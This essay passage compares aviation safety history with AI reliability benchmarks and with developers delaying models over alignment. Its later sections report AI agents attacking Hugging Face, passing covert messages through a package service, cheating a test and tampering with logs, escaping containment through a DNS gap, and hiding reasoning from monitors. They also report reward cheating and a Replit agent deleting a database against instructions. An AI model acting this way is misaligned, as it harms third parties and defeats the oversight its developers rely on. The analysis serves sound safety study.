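The first figure may be too high for the United States, where Code7700's *Whiskey Air* puts the earlier rate at 5 to 10 fatal accidents per million departures and the current one below 0.2. For the industry worldwide, MIT Jameel Clinic's *Stratospheric safety standards* cites a 2022 risk of 0.11, which it equates to one fatal accident in 25,214 years of daily flights. That is about 9.2 million flights, so the 0.11 must be per million. A passenger's risk on a US airline is now less than 1 in 98 million,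 according to the University of North Dakota's *What the AI industry could learn from airlines on safety* (2025).

Airlines now make about 40 million flights a year. At the accident rate estimated for the 1970s, they would have a fatal accident almost every day, and far fewer people would probably fly. An accident rate that a small industry can survive may stop a large one from growing, so as traffic increased, airlines and manufacturers had to keep reducing the rate to reach their own goals.

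The improvement is not permanent, though. Code7700 lists seven fatal American airline accidents from 2000 to February 2009 and only one since, the January 2025 collision of an American Airlines flight with an Army helicopter near Washington, which killed 67 people. The list leaves out a few accidents in which a single passenger died. After the collision, investigators searched existing records and found that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other near that airport more than 15,000 times in a little over three years, yet nobody had moved the helicopter route.

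### Hunt's study and the 737 MAX

In 2020 Will Hunt, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, studied whether competition in aviation would cause a race to the bottom, in which companies cut safety work because their rivals do and use AI before it is safe. *The State of AI Ethics Report (January 2021)* (2021) says Hunt found little evidence that competitive pressure would overwhelm safety when the industry adopted automation. Companies hesitated to use AI in critical roles until standards existed, and the industry discouraged competition over safety because an accident at one company frightened passengers of every company. Gupta (2020), in another summary of the study, *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, describes something more like a gentle race to the top.

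Two of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft had crashed shortly before. In 2010 Airbus announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines, and the next year American Airlines, a loyal Boeing customer, prepared to order it in large numbers. Boeing responded by putting bigger engines on the 737 rather than designing a new aircraft. The engines tended to lift the nose in some conditions, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed the nose down. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, although the aircraft had two, and the pilots' manual did not describe it.

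Faulty sensor readings on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019 caused MCAS to force the nose down repeatedly until each aircraft crashed. The two crashes killed 346 people. Center for AI Policy's *What Boeing’s Negligence Reveals About Corporate Incentives* (2024) treats the crashes as a case of Boeing putting profit before safety and stresses that the company withheld information from regulators. In 2024 Boeing agreed to plead guilty to fraud, but a judge rejected the agreement.

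The summary of Hunt's study uses the same crashes to show how much a company loses when it gets safety wrong. Regulators grounded the MAX for 20 months in the United States, which cost Boeing roughly $20 billion. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the new model, which gave Boeing a reason to play down the changes. For 300 aircraft, the payment would have been $300 million, or about 1.5% of what the grounding cost.

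Even a penalty of that size didn't deter Boeing, evidently because its managers didn't expect the software to bring down an aircraft. Boeing had presented MCAS as a small extension of an existing system, so it wasn't treated with the caution that Hunt found toward new automation. After the first crash, the FAA let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, even though the agency estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

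Boeing's position in the market may also have mattered. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who had fallen behind in a simplified race were more likely to choose unsafe development over safe development. Participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. This evidence is only suggestive, since they faced no lawsuits over crashes, but Boeing did make its choices about the MAX while trying to catch up with Airbus. Hunt's conclusion therefore seems right about the industry's usual behaviour but too reassuring about a company under pressure whose regulator depends on it for information.

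### Why safety paid

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) asks why companies in other industries where speed matters, such as pharmaceuticals, don't all race to the bottom on safety. The most plausible answer it gives is that regulation, liability and market forces make those companies bear more of the cost of their failures. In aviation, much of this depends on how visible crashes are. A crash happens at a known time and leaves wreckage and bodies. It also usually kills the pilots, so pilots have strong reasons of their own to insist on safety.

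After a crash, passengers' fear reduces sales across the industry. Suppose one of ten equally large airlines has a crash, and all ten lose 2% of their sales for a year. The other nine bear 90% of the loss, so they have reason to want safety rules that the tenth must follow. This may be why airlines share safety data even though they compete fiercely on fares. Public investigators publish the causes of accidents, and pilots and mechanics can report mistakes anonymously and without punishment, so airlines can learn from each other's accidents and near misses.

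Liability probably mattered less for international flights at first, because a 1929 treaty usually limited what an airline owed for a passenger's death to about $8,300. Much higher limits came only in the 1960s.

Put to the main lags in this history, the five questions have these answers:

| Lag | Did it limit the builders? | Who recognised it? | Critical problem | Who paid? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
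| Balance and steering | Completely | A few glider pilots | A control that grows with the wing | The Wrights | Corrected by 1903 |
| Flying in cloud | Yes, through cancelled flights | Airlines and the Army | Flying without seeing | Guggenheim Fund, then airlines | Corrected from 1929 |
| Stalls near the ground | Very little | Harry Guggenheim, from accident reports | Safe flight at low speed | Guggenheim Fund and Curtiss | Few buyers, though flaps spread later |
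| Collisions | Increasingly, as traffic and speed grew | Pilots and controllers | One system for all traffic | Mostly taxpayers | New agency in 1958, with later failures |
| MCAS | Only after the grounding | Some people at Boeing | Two sensors and weaker commands | Boeing | Corrected in 2020 |

The Guggenheim Fund recognised both blind flying and stalls, defined each as a specific problem, and paid for solutions that worked. Only the blind flying problem kept airlines from making flights they wanted to make, and they bought the solution to that one.

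### Which of these features AI has

AI failures can also be visible, and users who suffer them can switch to a competitor. AI companies may share a reputation, as airlines do, since one company's disaster could bring regulation on all of them. But most AI failures so far have been less frightening than a plane crash, and the people who build a model are not directly endangered when it fails.

Investigation and liability are also weaker for AI than for aviation. A new type of airliner cannot carry passengers until a government has certified it. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), AI companies and the evaluators they hire are largely responsible for verifying the safety of the most powerful systems, and outsiders can see little of how the companies test models or manage risk. A court would find it hard to decide whether a developer had been careless without knowing what the developer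 had tested. Incident reporting could help, provided someone has the power to act on the reports.

Airliners also keep much the same design for decades, so every investigation makes thousands of later flights safer. AI developers, by contrast, replace their models within months, and a flaw found in one may be missing from the next or take another form. The wreckage of an aircraft contains evidence of what caused the crash, whereas a model with hidden misalignment might do harm that nobody recognises as an accident.

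## How unreliability limits the use of AI and how users work around it

Unlike an airline with a new type of aircraft, a business can start using a new AI model on the day it comes out, and has to find out for itself how often the model fails. If the model fails too often for the job, the business can do without it, but it often loses less by having someone check the work or by giving the model only jobs where mistakes do little damage. Unreliability could therefore be holding AI back a great deal or hardly at all, depending on how effective these workarounds are.

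### What a success rate leaves out

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites three AI agents that seemed capable in internal assessments but failed in use. An assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. OpenAI's Operator bought something without getting the user's confirmation, and a New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice. Developers usually report the share of test tasks an agent completes correctly on a single attempt. A customer can't learn from that figure whether the agent would succeed at the same task again, or whether its failures are badly formatted answers or deleted files.

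Their own reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. To measure consistency, they run an agent on the same task five times. If it succeeds on a share p of the attempts, its outcome consistency for that task is

(2p − 1)²

An agent scores 1 if it succeeds all five times, 0.36 if it succeeds four times, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times. The consistency score also depends on whether the agent takes similar steps and uses similar amounts of computing each time.

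To measure robustness, they reword the instructions, make some of the agent's tools fail and change the format of its data, then divide its accuracy under each condition by its ordinary accuracy. To measure predictability, they ask the agent after each task how confident it is. An agent that is 90% sure loses 0.01 points if it was right and 0.81 if it was wrong. They score rule-breaking separately, because an agent that behaves well 99 times and causes a catastrophe the hundredth time would still have a good average.

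The updated study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Rabanser and colleagues tested them on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates airline customer service, and they used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

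Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but the reliability score rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench, which tests customer service tasks, and barely at all on GAIA, possibly because customer service is more structured. Agents that could solve a task often failed when they tried it again. They handled broken tools well, but many did worse when the researchers reworded a request without changing its meaning. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Recent models were much better at judging their own chances of success. They also broke fewer rules on τ-bench, though wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation.

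The score deliberately leaves out accuracy, so users may have seen a large improvement even though the score rose only slightly. An agent that fails a task every time is perfectly consistent. If a better model lets it succeed half the time, its consistency on that task falls to zero, although it has become more useful. Robustness can also stay the same while an agent improves. If an agent's accuracy rises from 50% to 80%, and rewording the instructions always makes it lose a tenth of its correct answers, it gets 72 out of 100 reworded tasks right instead of 45, but its robustness doesn't change. Rabanser and colleagues also tested only one agent setup on each set of tasks, and other setups might do better.

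No current model is close to always being right on realistic tasks. A model that was always right would also be consistent, so enough capability would make a model reliable. Until then, two models with the same accuracy can be very different to work with, depending on how easily users can predict their failures.

### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR publishes time horizons at both 50% and 80% success rates, and the ratio between them indicates how much shorter tasks must be for a user who can tolerate fewer failures. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists the values in METR's data file as of October 2026, and *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the values for GPT-5.

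| Model and release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2.3 hours | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 6.0 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 5.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 10.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (February 2026) | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 4.3 |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 6.3 |
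| Claude Mythos Preview, early version (April 2026) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 5.6 |

If agents had the same chance of failing in each minute's worth of work, the ratio would be 3.1 for every model. All seven ratios are higher, and most are fairly close to the 6.6 implied by Ord's later curve, in which the chance of failing falls as a task goes on. Requiring a higher success rate therefore shortens the horizon more than it would if the chance of failing were constant.

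Many jobs need more than 80% reliability. *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay about METR's early results, says real-world tasks often require 95% or higher. If METR's curve for Claude Mythos Preview held that far, the model's 95% horizon would be about 27 minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

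Even the published horizons are uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% figure could be anywhere from 5.3 to 60.6 hours, so its ratio of 10 may mean very little. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 models and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so equal ratios can correspond to unequal differences in difficulty.

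The growth rate of the time horizons is more certain than their length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3, but that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. METR reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates. It estimates a doubling time of 129 days since 2023. At that rate, with the 50% horizon 5.6 times as long as the 80% horizon, agents reach 80% success on METR's tasks of a given length about ten and a half months after they reach 50%.

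This is compatible with the flat scores that Rabanser and colleagues found. As a model becomes more capable, it can fail less often at three-hour tasks but remain just as erratic on tasks at the edge of its ability. Most customers want fewer failures on the three-hour tasks, but an unattended agent will still encounter some tasks at the edge of its ability.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. Most of the human completion times for METR's new tasks are estimates.

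### From test tasks to everyday work

Agents do much worse on the work that AI companies' own staff give them. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed without human intervention 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work, with rates of 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

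A curve through the two October figures would put the 50% horizon at a little over two hours and the 80% horizon at about 16 minutes. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam reached the same 80% figure for OpenAI and about nine minutes for Google. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), estimates extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google, which works out to roughly nine and six hours.

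Part of this difference comes from how the tasks are timed. METR times skilled contractors who have never seen the project, whereas a company's researchers know their own code, so a job that takes a researcher 16 minutes might take a newcomer much longer. METR's tasks are also self-contained and have clear rules for success, and agents do worse on messier tasks. But a factor of more than 30 is a lot for these differences to explain, and OpenAI reports weaker results on its staff's tasks than on METR's original ones.

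The newest models have the same difficulty. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. That could reflect poor judgment or missing skills as well as unreliability. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design AI evaluations its researchers could use, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Running the same model again wouldn't have helped if it never produced a good design. However, Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, where every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

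### What people say holds them back

Rabanser and colleagues cite a global Anthropic study of more than 80,000 people in which unreliability was the most common concern about AI. The category covered made-up facts, other inaccuracies and the work of checking for them. This is evidence that people recognise the lag, but weaker evidence that it stops them from using AI, because people can complain about a model's mistakes and still find it worth using.

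Low use of AI in a business doesn't settle whether unreliability is the obstacle. The software may cost too much, nobody on the staff may know how to use it, or it may not be able to read the company's records. Counting how many firms mention each obstacle in a survey doesn't show which one matters most. A company that distrusts the model's answers and keeps its records on paper may report both obstacles, but it would not start using the model even if the answers were perfectly accurate. It would be more informative to ask firms what they would do if the error rate fell by 90% and nothing else changed.

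An obstacle that looks like unreliability can be a lack of access. *The Shape of AI*, Ethan Mollick's One Useful Thing essay applying Hughes's term to AI, describes how researchers used GPT-4.1 to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews. These reviews combine many medical studies to find out what the evidence supports. The model did about 12 work-years of ordinary work in two days and was more accurate than the human reviewers, but it could not open supplementary files or email scientists for unpublished data. These gaps accounted for less than 1% of the errors, yet someone with expertise still had to deal with them. A more reliable model with the same access would have had the same trouble.

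Other limits come from outside the model. Mollick points out that a drug found by AI still needs clinical trials with real patients, and the regulator requires people to review the application. If AI produced ten times as many good candidates, the queue for approval would get longer.

### Four ways to use an unreliable agent

**People review the work.** Rabanser and colleagues think human review explains why coding assistants are so widely used despite their mistakes. A programmer reads each suggestion before accepting it, so a bad one is only a nuisance. AT&T similarly relied on people when it kept operators at its switchboards.

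Review can make even a poor success rate worthwhile. If a person would take T minutes to do a task, and the agent succeeds with probability p, then delegating saves time as long as checking the result takes less than

p × T

At OpenAI's 46% success rate, an agent given a three-hour task saves an average of 83 minutes, before subtracting the time spent checking its work. A researcher who can check the result in 20 minutes therefore saves about an hour on average, even though more than half the attempts fail and the researcher then has to start from scratch. The agent would be useless if nobody checked its work or if checking took as long as doing the task.

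Review would take less time if the agent could flag the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose the agent gets 100 of 1,000 tasks wrong. If it is always least confident about those 100, a reviewer can find them all by checking a tenth of the work. If its confidence is unrelated to its mistakes, checking 100 tasks finds about ten mistakes. An agent that reported 90% confidence in every answer would be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores would not help the reviewer find the mistakes. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models had become better at separating their successes from their failures on τ-bench. On GAIA, the models had not noticeably improved and some of the newest were worse, so reviewers of general work still have to read nearly everything.

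**The business limits what the agent may do.** An airline might let an agent issue refunds of up to $100 and send anything larger to an employee. The agent can still get the amount wrong, but each mistake costs at most $100. Such a limit is much safer than telling the agent to be careful. Replit's assistant deleted a database despite instructions not to, which it could not have done from an account without permission to delete it. But someone else then has to do the jobs the agent isn't permitted to do, and these may be the expensive ones the business most wanted to automate.

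**Software checks each step and the agent tries again.** Take the job with 100 steps that each go wrong 1% of the time, so that the whole job succeeds 37% of the time. Now add a test after every step that catches 90% of the errors and sends the agent back to redo the step. An error survives only if the test misses it, so the chance of a lasting error at each step is about

0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001

and the whole job succeeds with probability

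0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90

The agent itself is no better than before, and it takes only about one extra step per job on average. Most of the added work is in writing and running the tests. Reaching 99% would require tests that catch 99% of the errors. Black's amplifier similarly used a dependable circuit to correct an undependable tube.

**People work around AI's unreliability by giving it work that is easy to check.** It is easy to find out whether a program passes its tests, but nobody can quickly tell whether a research direction was a good choice. Developers also prefer checkable work. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and the developer's software rewards successful attempts, which is much easier if the software can recognise success. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where correct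 answers are easy to verify automatically. The workaround therefore also influences what AI gets better at next. As users bring it checkable jobs and developers train it on checkable jobs, AI falls further behind on work that depends on judgment.

### Where the workarounds fail

The retry calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently of the others. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that this is often untrue. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, close to its 50% horizon, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a perfect test and unlimited retries, it would get about two-thirds of the tasks right. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, five attempts would be enough for 97%.

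Suppose half the errors in the 100-step job come from things the agent cannot do. The tests still catch most of these errors, but retrying doesn't fix them, and the agent finishes the job correctly on its own only about 58% of the time. In most of the other cases it gets stuck and someone has to help, which is better than continuing with a mistake.

Tests can also miss the same errors. If two tests each catch 90% of errors and miss errors independently, only 1% of errors get past both, and the job succeeds 99% of the time. But if a business uses two copies of the same model as its tests, both may miss the same errors, in which case the second copy adds nothing and success stays at 90%. When Rabanser and colleagues used a language model to judge whether agents had broken rules, they warned that the judge had reliability problems of its own.

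An agent may also learn to pass the test without doing the work. METR (2026) could not reliably estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with its standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. According to Metavert, the model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure and more than 270 hours if METR counted it as success. The problem was not limited to this model. In an earlier set of results, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours. A customer who relied only on an automatic test would have accepted them.

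Some actions can't be undone, so they have to be checked beforehand. A test that runs after an agent has emailed a customer list to the wrong person can only report the problem. The confirmation step that Operator bypassed was meant to be a check of this kind. Rare, serious mistakes can also do more damage than all the ordinary ones combined. If 99 failures cost $5 each and the hundredth costs $100,000, the last one accounts for 99.5% of the loss, and halving the number of small failures would barely reduce the total.

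Human review fails when the reviewer can't judge the work. The New York chatbot's users asked about the law because they didn't know it, so they would have had trouble noticing when following an answer would break the law. METR's researchers could tell that the AI-designed evaluations were no use to them, but a company buying its first evaluation might not. Customers who most need an expert, whether a lawyer or an AI, are the least able to check the expert's work.

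### Growth despite the mistakes

AI systems have advanced quickly even though all these problems remain. When METR introduced its measure in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the best models had a 50% horizon of about an hour, according to *Where's my ten minute AGI?* Faisal's report of week-long tasks came about 20 months later. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 already had a horizon of about 12 hours in February, and within weeks Cotra concluded that the forecast had been much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026).

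Investors and researchers evidently think the current systems are worth paying for despite their unreliability. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that researchers at OpenAI were spending up to $23,000 a day on coding agents, although the agents failed at about half of the longer tasks and OpenAI described people as still central to AI development. Newsroom America also mentions a blockbuster stock-market launch by Anthropic.

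The developers' own research seems to be speeding up too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence, because METR had unusual access to the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the assessment as finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, probably in large part because AI was doing some of the research, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. If unreliable agents had been a serious obstacle to building better models, one would expect to see it here. But the estimate ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can't check how well supported the conclusion is.

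Whether unreliability is a reverse salient depends on the product being sold. Coding assistants whose users read every change have spread widely with their faults uncorrected, so unreliability is not a reverse salient for them. The case is much stronger for unattended agents. Rabanser and colleagues call reliability a hard prerequisite for these agents, and OpenAI's figures show how often a person still has to step in. Companies that want AI to take over whole jobs are still waiting, even if they are growing quickly by selling products that need supervision.

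That could change how much the lag matters overall. If the amount of work that agents produce doubles every four months, a researcher who spends one hour a day checking it in January will need eight hours a day by the following January. Automatic tests can do some of this checking, and better models will need fewer corrections. But where neither is enough, work will go only as fast as people can check it, and developers will have a stronger commercial reason to make agents that need less checking.

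## When developers delay or withhold models they cannot control

A business that puts up with an unreliable agent mostly risks its own money, but a model that nobody can control might hurt many other people, who might refuse to let the developer release it. In that case alignment would hold AI back even if plenty of customers wanted to buy the model.

### Aschenbrenner's forecast

In *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on alignment at OpenAI, predicted that this would happen. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Aschenbrenner addressed readers who wanted to build it first, whether to make great products or to beat China to it.

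The argument starts with the methods developers used to align their models, which depended on people judging what the models did. Once a model proposes 100,000 lines of code that nobody can follow, people can't tell good behaviour from bad, so they can't prevent the bad. Aschenbrenner thought researchers could solve this problem but were not on track to do so.

Aschenbrenner also expected frightening incidents to change society's attitude to AI abruptly, as had happened with covid. In February 2020 Americans seemed to be paying hardly any attention to the virus, and a few weeks later the country was in lockdown. He thought journalists, employees, company boards and national security officials would demand proof of safety, and nobody would accept a system widely thought to have a 10% chance of destroying humanity. Lesser dangers might also be enough to prevent deployment, since a company could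 hardly use a model throughout the economy if it couldn't keep the model from breaking the law.

A developer could finish a system and still be unable to release it, because the public would not accept "probably safe" while experts disagreed. Alignment could therefore become the "binding constraint", the limit that decides how far a developer gets whatever else it improves. Even someone who cared only about winning should then invest heavily in alignment. Aschenbrenner did not think such a barrier was certain, but pointed out that a 50% chance of one would be reason enough to invest. If a release is worth $20 billion, for example, and there is a 50% chance that the public will block it unless the developer has solved alignment, a solution is worth $10 billion on average.

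In Hughes's terms, Aschenbrenner identified a reverse salient before it appeared. His forecast also suggests that harm to outsiders could add to a builder's costs if the public refuses the technology, much as happened when New York's mayor turned off the arc lights. The forecast is hard to test because it includes no date or measure of alignment, and because Aschenbrenner allowed that the public response might be ineffectual.

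### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran AI agents in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to isolate a program from other systems, and reduced the agents' usual safeguards to see their full ability. The agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although nobody had told them to, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*.

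OpenAI used a service called Artifactory to bring software packages into its research computers. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, agents that should have been working separately wrote files to Artifactory to leave each other messages, and also reached the internet through it.

In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe what they learned in six days at OpenAI's offices. Greenblatt (2026) says in a summary of the same title that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Within four hours they had a cheat that worked on every task in the hacking test. They then spent days trying to trick the scoring software into accepting it, and tried to tamper with logs. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face directly, according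 to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, and the whole group exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. Artifactory became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and staff began treating this as a security incident the next day, before most of the activity that Greenblatt describes. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that autonomous agents had attacked it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face without realising that the agents were its own. It found out on 20 July, when it asked Hugging Face to cancel stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

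Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had earlier failed to act on several cases of models breaking out of test environments. The behaviour first emerged in May, according to CyberScoop's *Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*, and OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had.

### The pauses in August and September

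Right after the breach, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. According to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it restored a limited way to run code fairly quickly and then reviewed the remaining work case by case. In the post, dated 18 August, OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while researchers trained at a smaller scale and looked for more evidence of alignment. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research.

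Much of the continuing cost comes from monitoring. Small classifiers inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or piece of text, it produces. They pass suspicious cases to larger automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any reasoning it has written down. The system pages staff about the most serious cases, and OpenAI expects them to pause the run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

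OpenAI put the monitoring overhead at roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* treats this as a fifth of an entire computing cluster, which is too high. Even if a company used all its computing to run monitored models, the monitors would add 20% and use a sixth of the larger total. If it used only half its computing that way, they would add 10%.

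An agent got past the new barriers a month later. On 20 September it was practising a search task on an offline copy of the web when it found a gap in the filtering of the domain name system (DNS), which matches web addresses to computers. It used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours. According to a Chinese newspaper report, 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), OpenAI's reward system already penalised such escapes, so OpenAI had tried and failed to train the behaviour away.

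OpenAI then paused all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and all use of them with tools. The pause lasted from 20 September to 1 October, although OpenAI's statement in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) suggests that it stopped the affected run first and decided on the wider pause later. The company dropped that run and planned a new one with more alignment work. ChatGPT and the service that other companies build on kept working throughout.

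Anthropic took a different position in August. It had just argued in a 186-page report that it didn't need to pause as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Its models had also entered real companies' systems during tests, but in its case the test environments had internet access by mistake. A single newspaper, 北京商报, reports that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability and paused non-essential training. In October Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations because Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, as it announced in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The suspension makes it harder to test how a model behaves online, but it doesn't stop Anthropic from training or selling models.

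### Rules for training, staff use and release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's development into research, use by staff and release to the public. A model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage.

During research, OpenAI relies mostly on containment and monitoring. It trains its most advanced models offline, behind several separate barriers, and it can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to do so. 日本時事新聞 reports that the company does this because, at the current level of research, it can't count on alignment alone to prevent harm.

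Once staff use a model for their own work, it can reach the internet, the company's internal messages and its source code. Containment then offers much less protection, so OpenAI depends more on alignment, classifiers that block dangerous requests, and monitoring. Before a public release, OpenAI adds safety tests, including tests by outsiders for the most capable models. After the release, it looks for users who misuse its models.

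Alignment therefore matters more at each step toward release to customers. A badly aligned model might be acceptable in a well-sealed laboratory, but it should fail the review for staff use. It's too early to know how strict the reviews will be. OpenAI carries them out itself, overseen by a committee of its board, and decides what evidence is good enough.

A model kept inside the laboratory may not be fully contained either. In October OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described how the company had its strongest models attack its new barriers. The models escaped from hardened virtual machines, found new routes to the internet and communicated between tasks that should have been isolated. It's much better for OpenAI to learn this from its own tests than from another company's security team, but each new generation of models will need better barriers.

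### Containment, misalignment and dangerous skill

Besides misalignment, a developer may hold a model back for two other reasons. Its containment may be poor, so that the model can get to places its developers meant to keep it out of. Or it may have a dangerous skill, which is a problem even if the model does exactly what its user asks.

The agents that breached Hugging Face were able to hack a real company and willing to do it for the sake of a test, and Artifactory gave them a way out. If any one of these conditions had been missing, the attack would probably not have happened, so the breach alone can't show that alignment is what holds AI back. A company in a hurry will work on whichever fault it can deal with fastest. Engineers can close a network route in days or weeks, but nobody knows how long it would take to make a model unwilling to look for one.

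The delay to Astra, OpenAI's next major model, is easier to classify. On 7 August OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity skill. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed this on 1 September. It explained that, with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Even a perfectly obedient model with that skill would be dangerous in a criminal's hands. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rules for dangerous capabilities, a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

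OpenAI said it slowed Astra's release because of the model's cybersecurity skill, so the delay is weak evidence for a forecast about alignment. Misalignment may still have contributed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*.

### Models that stay inside the company

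The best evidence for Aschenbrenner's view came in late November. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources who knew about the companies' internal debates. They said many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. Some employees thought researchers could fix the problem, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The sources described models that cheated to earn rewards, and models that hid their reasoning or wrote a false version of it for the monitors.

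OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage, and that it had already delayed pre-training to improve security for a recent model. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from large amounts of data.

Still, the sources are anonymous, and an employee's fear doesn't show that the company decided to delay or withhold a model. Developers also nearly always have unreleased models stronger than their public ones, because they finish training a model before they release it. To show that alignment is holding such a model back, one would need to know that the company would otherwise have released it by now.

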